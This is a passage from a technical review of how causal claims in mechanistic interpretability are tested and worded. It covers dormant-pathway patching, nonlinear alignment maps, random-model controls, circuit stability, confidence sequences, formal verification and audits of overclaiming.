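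Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on IOI. They used DAS to look for a single direction that represents which of the two names comes first, both in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had not found this MLP to contribute significantly. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space cannot affect the output. To check for a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in this disconnected space and patched again.

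| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average. Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that this MLP has learned to carry the position of the names.

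The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. The check is less strict here, because every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component. Makelov and colleagues instead defined the connected part as what the three Name Mover Heads can read. About 91% of the direction's length lies in that part, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test would also reject good explanations. In the small network, changing h by (0, −1, 2) leaves the output unchanged, so even the h₃ direction has a disconnected part. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, although everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal.

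This objection is only partly right. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. If we rescale the vector, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse. But the dormant direction then passes too. The network has a single output, so only one line in its hidden space is connected to it, and the test reduces every direction to that line. The small network therefore illustrates a dormant pathway well but is a bad place to try out the test. In GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs, the test did show how much the effect depended on the disconnected part.

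Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can halve without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer on its own. Using IIA would have prevented the mistake in this case, but it would also miss components that make a real but partial contribution.

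Makelov and colleagues also tried to change GPT-2 XL's answers about facts, such as making it answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. They learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction only has to return the other prompt's answer. The direction should be learned from many facts and tested on new ones. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI result, which was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

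The two groups largely agree on the IOI measurements. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. But they reject the word "illusion" because they consider such directions to be facts about how the network represents information.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, uses Makelov and colleagues' counterexample to distinguish controlling an output from recovering the model's ordinary computation. In the small network, patching along v controls the output perfectly, which may be all that someone who wants to steer the model needs. But the network does not compute its output through v, because h₂ is 0 on every ordinary input. The survey grades an intervention with the predicted effect as moderate support for a claim about mechanism, and requires tests of alternative pathways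 for stronger support.

Edits to sparse autoencoder features have another unintended route to the output. The autoencoder reconstructs an activation h only approximately, so replacing h with an edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error, and this alone might change the answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit and D is the decoder. This isolates the effect of the edit, although h′ may still be an activation that never occurs naturally.

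### A flexible map can do the computing itself

The rotation in DAS is a linear map, so it can miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values from real inputs, and it needs five assumptions:

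- There are at most countably many inputs, which is true of text.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer keeps all the information about the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute any variable from it, including a carry that the network never uses. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The computation that the claim attributes to the network then happens in the map.

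The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one, using an invertible neural network. On IOI, they tested an algorithm whose single variable is the order of the names. The map reached 100% IIA on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models cannot do the task, so they have no mechanism for doing it. Fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters also fail at the task, but the map still aligned them with the algorithm, less accurately.

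Flexible maps can also hide where a network represents something. In the small network that compares two pairs of objects, the comparisons were easy to find with linear maps in the early layers but much harder to find in the third. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer showed where the comparisons were.

When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that had not appeared in its training data, IIA was low. Tests on new prompts with familiar names had not exposed this problem, so the held-out data must differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised.

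The best argument for a linear map is that more of the computation has to come from the model. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn IOI around step 3,000. The linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find the argument for linear maps intuitively convincing but admit they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

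Researchers can report IIA for several maps, from simple to flexible, on both the trained and the untrained model, so that their conclusions don't rely on a single choice of map. The difference between the two models' scores is more informative than either score alone. For the eight-layer map on IOI, this difference is about zero, so even a perfect score doesn't show what training added.

### The same structure may appear in a random network

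In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs a similar check, in which researchers run the complete method on a model that cannot contain the claimed mechanism and see whether the method still finds it.

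The paper turns this into a hypothesis test. Run the method on the trained model and on B copies with random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level. None of the copies needs training.

The experiments use probes, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent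 the input tokens, and remains after they pass through random layers.

Randomising only part of a model can show where the information comes from. The paper kept Pythia 160M's trained embeddings, randomised everything after them, and used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the trained layers add some geographic structure, but much of what a probe finds there was already in the embeddings.

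In these results, probing the other layers gives no clear evidence that training put the information there, although those layers may still contain it. A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information. Supporting a causal claim requires repeating the whole search and its interventions on the random network, as Sutter and colleagues did.

Doing better than a random network is still a weak test, as the paper points out. Both nodes in its two-node example would pass, so the test would not show which circuit is right. A partly trained model is often a harder comparison. For example, Pythia 410M at step 1,000 has learned something about language but cannot yet do IOI.

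### Matching controls to rival explanations

No single control covers all of these cases. Claims about a direction also need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough change to an activation might alter the model's answer regardless of the change's direction.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Another circuit or algorithm fits equally well | Alternative circuit: repeat the search, test each circuit on the other's prompts, and look for an intervention on which they disagree | Both candidates pass every test |
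| The patch works through a dormant pathway | Natural-pathway check: patch the whole component, then only the connected part of the direction | Most of the effect disappears |
| The alignment map does the computing | Restricted map: compare linear and flexible maps, and test on new names | IIA is high only with a flexible map or familiar names |
| The method finds this structure without any learning | Untrained model: run the complete method on at least 20 random copies | The random copies score about as high |
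| Any change of this size would alter the answer | Random direction: make equally large changes at the same place | The effects are about the same |

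## Measuring the uncertainty of a causal claim and proving bounds on it

A claim can pass all of these controls and still rest on one score from one set of prompts. Other prompts would give a different score, and perhaps a different circuit. Researchers can measure this variation and put an interval around the score. For small models, they can sometimes prove a bound that holds for every input in a stated set.

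### How much a discovered circuit varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuits found by EAP-IG and related methods depend on the data and the settings. They used three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. For each task, they made 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn from the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. They also tried new prompts from the same source and paraphrased prompts.

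| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Overlap is again the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

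Bootstrapping changed the circuits most, which is odd because it reuses the original prompts. The rows are not fully comparable, because nobody paraphrased the subject-verb prompts. The averages are good evidence that circuits vary, but they don't reliably show which cause of that variation matters most.

Settings had even larger effects. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG that combined scores differently and used different replacement values returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges, with only three edges in common. But the two circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts. The IOI circuits in the same model also varied a lot, but they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about good circuits.

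Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of patching an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An average over many prompts can still be reliable. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation equal to the mean, the standard error is only about 3% of the mean. But circuit discovery then applies a cut-off, and edges with nearly equal scores can easily swap ranks.

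Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. This is a harsh standard for small circuits, since two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 6/8, or 0.75. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, because some of it may be noise that better methods could remove.

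*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) removes some of that noise with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, whereas CEAP multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 1, and doesn't change in the second, where the slope is 0. EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and CEAP gives 1 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 4, which is the activation's effect over the two steps. Circuits found from separate sets of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

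Circuits can differ between prompt templates, and a better formula cannot remove those differences. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. An average over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each, so researchers who make a claim about "the" circuit need to state their mix of prompts.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee stability instead of measuring it. They delete each prompt at random with probability p, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as in or out of the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs agree, and otherwise the method abstains. With high confidence, no r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset can then change the decision, where

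r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, each run uses only about a tenth of the prompts, and r is 4. Since r could not exceed 6 even with perfect agreement, the guarantee covers a few edits but not a whole new sample. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate.

### From a score to an interval

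Once the circuit or description is fixed, we still need to know how far its measured score could be from the true one. Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests give a pass or a fail, whereas an interval also gives the size of the effect. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) explains how to calculate such an interval.

The first step is to choose an input distribution D, meaning which prompts count and how often, and an intervention distribution Π, meaning the same for swaps or patches. Each test draws an input X and an intervention I and returns a score Y between 0 and 1. The estimand is the mean score,

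θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π.

For IIA, Y is 1 if the model and the description agree and 0 if they don't. For patching, Y is the share of the original logit difference that the patch recovers, clipped to between 0 and 1. Clipping keeps Y bounded but changes the quantity being estimated. Recoveries of −0.5 and 1 average 0.25 without clipping and 0.5 with it, so a patch that does harm on some prompts looks better than it is.

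Hoeffding's inequality then limits the error without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. After n independent tests, the probability that the observed mean is off by more than e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to d and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05. A half-width of 0.05 takes 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 interventions after rounding up. A half-width of 0.01 takes 18,445, because an interval one-fifth as wide requires 25 times as many interventions.

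Suppose a description agrees with the model on 690 of 738 swaps. The IIA is 93.5%, with an interval from 88.5% to 98.5%, so the data do not yet support a claim that the IIA is at least 90%. The swaps also have to be independent. If all 738 used the same ten prompts, we would learn little about other prompts.

The best of many candidates probably scored well partly by chance, so selecting it requires the correction that Shi and colleagues used for edges, which divides the allowed failure probability d by the number of candidates. With this correction for all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a half-width of 0.05 would take 1,732 interventions per head instead of 738.

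### Looking at the results before the end

The formula assumes that n is fixed in advance. In practice, people run 100 tests, look at the result, and run more if it is unclear. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With ten looks, Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that the total chance of a miss is at most 50%. The real chance is lower because the looks share data, but it grows with every look. Someone who stops at the first good result also tends to stop when random variation has made the result look better than it is.

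A confidence sequence solves this with a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain θ at once with 95% probability. One can then look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest version spreads the 5% over all possible sample sizes, using

dₙ = 6d / (π²n²)

in place of d. These values add up to d, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The price is width. At 738 tests the half-width is 0.109, and it takes 4,172 tests to get down to 0.05.

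Treating the data as a series of bets gives a narrower sequence. Suppose we want to rule out that a description disagrees with the model on 10% of swaps. We start with a capital of 1 and bet on agreement. At the largest stake that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. If the true rate were 10%, the bet would be fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. After 62 agreements in a row the capital passes 20, so we can reject the 10% rate with 95% confidence.

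The betting version used in the experiments adjusts its stakes as it goes and needs 64 agreements in a row. The Hoeffding sequence needs 889 because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible. Betting has the largest advantage when nearly all the scores are the same.

Asiaee also simulated 500 evaluations in which someone checked the interval after every ten tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true value in 96.6% of these simulations.

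### Searching for failures without changing the claim

After seeing a few failures, an evaluator may want to test more cases like them. A plain average over those cases would make the explanation look worse than it is under Π. The remedy is to multiply each score by

w = Π(I) / q(I),

where q(I) is the probability with which the evaluator actually chose that intervention.

Suppose the description always fails on a rare type of intervention, which makes up 1% of interventions under Π, and never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is 1%. An evaluator who tests the rare type half of the time sees failures in 50% of tests. Weighting each rare case by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 corrects the failure rate to 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%.

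Very large weights would make the average unstable, so Asiaee draws a share 1 − α of the interventions from Π itself. This keeps every weight at or below 1 / (1 − α). Evaluators can change the search after every result, as long as they choose each intervention before scoring it.

In the experiments, a search that learned from past failures needed more tests than ordinary sampling. To show that a poor explanation was below 70% fidelity, the search needed a median of 118 tests, against 88 for sampling. To show that a borderline one was above 90%, it needed 3,800, against 1,217. There were only five runs of each, though, and the poor explanation failed on almost half of the interventions. A search should be more useful when failures are rare, but these experiments did not cover that case.

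### Results on MNIST and IOI

In the MNIST experiment, Asiaee simplified the second hidden layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 64, 128 or 256 of its 512 units. Some simplifications kept the units that vary most, some merged the removed units into the kept ones, and some chose which units to keep at random. Each test gave each kept unit, with probability s, its value from another image. It did this in both the original and the simplified network, then checked whether they gave the same digit.

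| Simplified network | Fidelity, s = 0.5 | Fidelity, s = 0.1 | Tests to certify 90% at s = 0.1: Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable, 256 units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merged, 256 units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Random, 256 units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Most variable, 128 units | 0.493 | 0.917 | over 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Merged, 64 units | 0.462 | 0.929 | over 10,000 | 1,813 |

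The same simplified network has a fidelity of 99% under mild swaps and 69% under severe ones, so a fidelity figure means little without the swap probability.

The choice of confidence interval can also determine whether the data support a difference between methods. In a paired comparison at s = 0.5, merging disagreed with the original network 3.3 percentage points less often than random selection did. The Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 6.7 points, was too wide to support a difference, but the betting interval, with a half-width of 1.6 points, was narrow enough. When a comparison doesn't support a difference, the chosen interval may have been too wide to detect it.

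The tests on IOI in GPT-2 Small restored a circuit's original activations during a run on the counterfactual prompt. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the logit difference. With 2,000 prompts, the Hoeffding interval had a half-width of about 7 percentage points, too wide to tell the circuits apart. The betting interval had a half-width of about 0.5 points, narrow enough to distinguish the 13-head circuit (97.2%) from the 7-head one (95.9%), but not from those with 9 heads (97.0%) or 11 (97.1%).

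The three-head circuit shows the limits of such a certificate. It scored 96.4%, and 840 prompts were enough to certify a score of at least 95%. But its heads are Name Movers, which copy the name at the end of the computation, so restoring their outputs also restores what earlier heads computed for them. The score therefore does not show that three heads can identify the indirect object on their own, and more prompts would only measure the same score more precisely. Asiaee states that the method certifies only the score, and that the explanation still depends on its identification assumptions.

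A confidence interval also can't show that an experiment was faulty. When the MNIST network was simplified by a fourth method, used as a baseline, the result agreed with the original only about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten digits, even with 384 of the 512 units kept. Removing the same number of units at random left 98.8% agreement, so something was probably wrong with the baseline, even though its confidence interval was as valid as the others.

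### Proving that a circuit holds over a whole region

Sampling can miss rare failures. After 738 tests with no failures, a failure rate of 0.4% is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. A proof can rule out all failures within a stated region.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves guarantees about circuits in small image classifiers. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance of the full model's for every image in a region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 in each pixel. To check this, the method joins the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then bounds the difference between the model's output and the circuit's.

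The search starts with the full model and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance. The table compares this search with a version that replaces the proof with ordinary tests on three images at a time.

| Images | Components in the model | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Average size: ordinary | Average size: proved | Time per proved circuit |
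|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all hold over their regions by construction. The low figures for ordinary circuits depend partly on the criterion, which for digits allows the correct answer's logit to change by up to two. When the criterion instead required the winning digit to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary digit circuits held.

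Larger regions also make the guarantee less useful for interpretation, because the proved circuits can include almost the whole model and so explain very little about it. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel instead of 0.01, the proved digit circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

A second guarantee, patching robustness, covers the values that replace activations outside the circuit. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every set of replacement values that inputs in the region could produce. Only 58% of the digit circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation met this standard.

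### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Besides local and cardinal minimality, the same paper defines two more standards. Its example is a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components combined by XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

Equal components cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit is valid if it always gives this output.

| Kind | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
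| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller valid circuit exists | v₁ |

In the XOR network, removing one component at a time can get stuck at v₁, v₂ and v₃, because v₂ and v₃ can only be removed together. This cannot happen if validity is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. A component that cannot be removed from a circuit then cannot be removed from any smaller circuit inside it, so a single pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Validity is not monotonic in the XOR network, because v₁ alone is a valid circuit and adding v₂ makes it invalid.

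Requiring both input and patching robustness makes validity monotonic if the patching region contains the input region and activations from different inputs can occur together. The second condition is hard to meet because later activations in a network depend on earlier ones.

Monotonicity also helps find the smallest circuit. If removing a set of components breaks the full model, every valid circuit must contain at least one of those components. No valid circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest collection that includes a component from every such set found so far. Some of the digit circuits matched this lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit is valid.

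The digit network has 10,479 parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 Small. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) designs and modifies transformers so that a solver can check claims about their circuits. It does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models.

### Judging an explanation by the proof it yields

A proof can also measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Each has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to.

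To prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, one writes a program that computes a number from the weights and shows that this number can never exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. Running the model on all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. An explanation of how the model works should make the proof shorter without loosening the bound too much.

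| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a better way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The 95.3% proof relies on attention averaging over the numbers in a sequence, so if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They replace the rest of the attention pattern with its worst possible values, so each proof works like an ablation chosen to do the most damage possible.

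Models that fitted the simplified attention pattern more closely tended to get tighter bounds, even when the proofs were the same length. This supports using the bound to grade an explanation, although how closely a model fitted the pattern accounted for at most about 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The last two rows of the table show how a clumsy proof of a good explanation can give a loose bound. Suppose two terms of a sum are y and −y, where y is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the minimum of each term gives a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10. Moving the part that depends on y into one term before taking minimums avoids this. The same idea doubled the guaranteed accuracy in the actual proofs.

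Worst-case reasoning also gets harder as models grow. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst possible combination of the small errors was large enough to make the guarantee worthless, although the actual error was tiny. They suggest that researchers may have to replace proofs with arguments about typical errors.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. The comparison would be more convincing if supporters of each explanation had written the proofs, since the writer's skill and effort affect the result. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models is that people have had to write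 them by hand.

### Predicting the result on new models

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes another check for claims about many networks, a three-stage procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the mechanism and register the test and its threshold before generating the test data. They then intervene on the mechanism in graded amounts, with controls. Finally, they test whether the claim itself holds in a new setting without retuning the method.

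The example concerns simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and the dimensions in them that stay the same whatever the input. The registered test had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained networks. At the threshold set in advance, 97.8% of its positive predictions were correct, and it identified 92% of the positive cases. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet their registered thresholds, so the procedure does reject claims.

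Graded interventions, or dose-response tests, help separate a specific effect from general damage. If a component controls a behaviour, small changes to it should usually have small effects and larger changes larger ones. An effect that appears only after an extreme change could mean that the intervention broke the network. A smooth response does not prove the mechanism, since general damage can also build up gradually, so controls are still needed.

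Most circuit claims concern a single trained model, such as GPT-2 Small, with no newly trained copies on which to test predictions. Researchers could still register predictions in advance about new prompts or interventions, but correct predictions would support the claim only for that model.

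## Wording a claim and auditing someone else's

Researchers can overstate what an experiment shows even when it is well controlled and its interval is narrow. Suppose a patch to one attention head lowers the logit difference, and researchers conclude that the head "encodes" the repeated name. The experiment shows how the patch affected the output, but "encodes" suggests that the model stores the name in that head and uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to check their wording against their evidence.

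### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl's levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. The table shows how to reword the sentence "This layer represents refusal" for each level, following an example by Joshi and colleagues. The sentence is about a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Rewritten sentence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | "A classifier can predict refusals from this layer's activations." | Whether the model uses this information |
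| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | "Replacing this layer's activations changes how often the model refuses our test prompts." | Whether this is how the model normally refuses, and whether the effect extends to new prompts |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | "The model complied with this prompt, but would have refused if this layer had had these other activations." | Whether the same change works on any other prompt |

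Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. A classifier could succeed on a layer's activations even if that layer played no part in refusing, because an earlier layer could hold a related concept that affects both the layer and the refusal. An average effect also does not show the effect on each prompt. If a patch lowers the logit difference by 1 on average, it might lower it by 2 on half the prompts and do nothing on the rest.

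Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable with current methods, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed when one thing changes. This view seems too strict for claims about activations. The prompt and the weights determine every activation in an ordinary forward pass, so we can run the same prompt again with one activation replaced and see what the model would have predicted. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to verify. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, we would need to know which activations constitute that recognition.

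### How often the wording is stronger than the evidence

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, giving each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. Activation patching counts as intervention, the second level, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as the third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result that the paper described as "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the overclaiming.

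Joshi and colleagues caution that many of these words are conventions of the field. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit the researchers found, and some people use "encodes" to mean that a classifier can extract the information. They ignored hedges such as "may encode" and qualifications elsewhere in a paper. The study therefore measures how a reader could interpret a sentence, and they warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

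The figure also depends on who labels the claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the original annotations under human oversight. When seven language models labelled the same claims independently, all seven agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of them. One of the seven was Opus 4.5, this time with a fixed prompt and no human help, and it found a gap in 41.9% of claims. Joshi and colleagues give a range of 47% to 54%, depending on how one treats conventional phrases, but the second Opus 4.5 result falls below that range, so the real uncertainty seems larger.

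Even their own materials classify "encodes" inconsistently. The annotation guide puts it at the third level, but the checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. A paper that trains a classifier and writes "encodes" therefore overclaims by two levels under the guide but not at all under the checklist. It is safer to describe the experiment instead, for example by saying that a classifier can decode the name from the head's output, or that replacing the output changes the answer.

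### Stating the assumptions

A claim worded at the right level can still depend on unstated identification assumptions, such as that a patch does not open a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position*, looked for such assumptions in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on them, although six discussed some in passing. Five papers presented a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to follow. Three more partly substituted a score for the assumptions. The other two, both critiques of evaluation methods, treated scores and assumptions separately.

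A second audit covered 30 papers. None had a section dedicated to assumptions, and either 19 or 26 used validation scores in their place, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the two coders.

Neither audit can show how common these practices are in the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details for the 30 papers. An abstract would rarely mention a section on assumptions even if the paper had one, so zero out of 30 is weak evidence that the papers lack one. Zero out of ten is better evidence, because that coder searched the main texts.

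Agreement between the two coders was also low on two of the four measures. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether a score took their place. Lin and Liu argue that the first figure supports their case, since coders would agree more easily if papers stated their assumptions clearly. That may be part of the reason, but an unclear coding rule would also lower agreement.

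It can be hard to tell whether a paper substitutes validation scores for assumptions or uses them to test assumptions. Lin and Liu put the IOI paper among the five that wholly substitute scores for assumptions. But one assumption they list for activation patching is that the circuit accounts for all the causal pathways, and Wang and colleagues tested almost exactly this with their completeness criterion. They wrote in the introduction that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", though they did leave other assumptions unstated.

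Lin and Liu propose that a paper should

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association,
2. name the strategy that is supposed to establish any causal claim,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each,
4. for each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it,
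5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu took the idea from econometrics, where authors routinely defend the assumptions behind a causal estimate. An obvious objection is that this adds paperwork without improving the evidence. They reply that reviewers should distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for common methods. But templates also make it easier to paste in standard paragraphs, and an author can meet the fourth requirement with one sentence and no experiment. Lin and Liu offer no evidence that papers with such sections make fewer false claims.

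Disclosure is not evidence, as the objection says, but it can show readers which evidence is missing. When a paper states "this patch works through a pathway the model normally uses", readers can ask whether anyone checked, and the check may take only a few extra runs. In their opening summary, Lin and Liu ask authors to "test or stress at least one core assumption". Requiring an actual test would answer most of the objection. The rules also apply only to causal claims, so an author can avoid them by describing the result more modestly, which is often the right correction.

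### Checking conclusions against code and outputs

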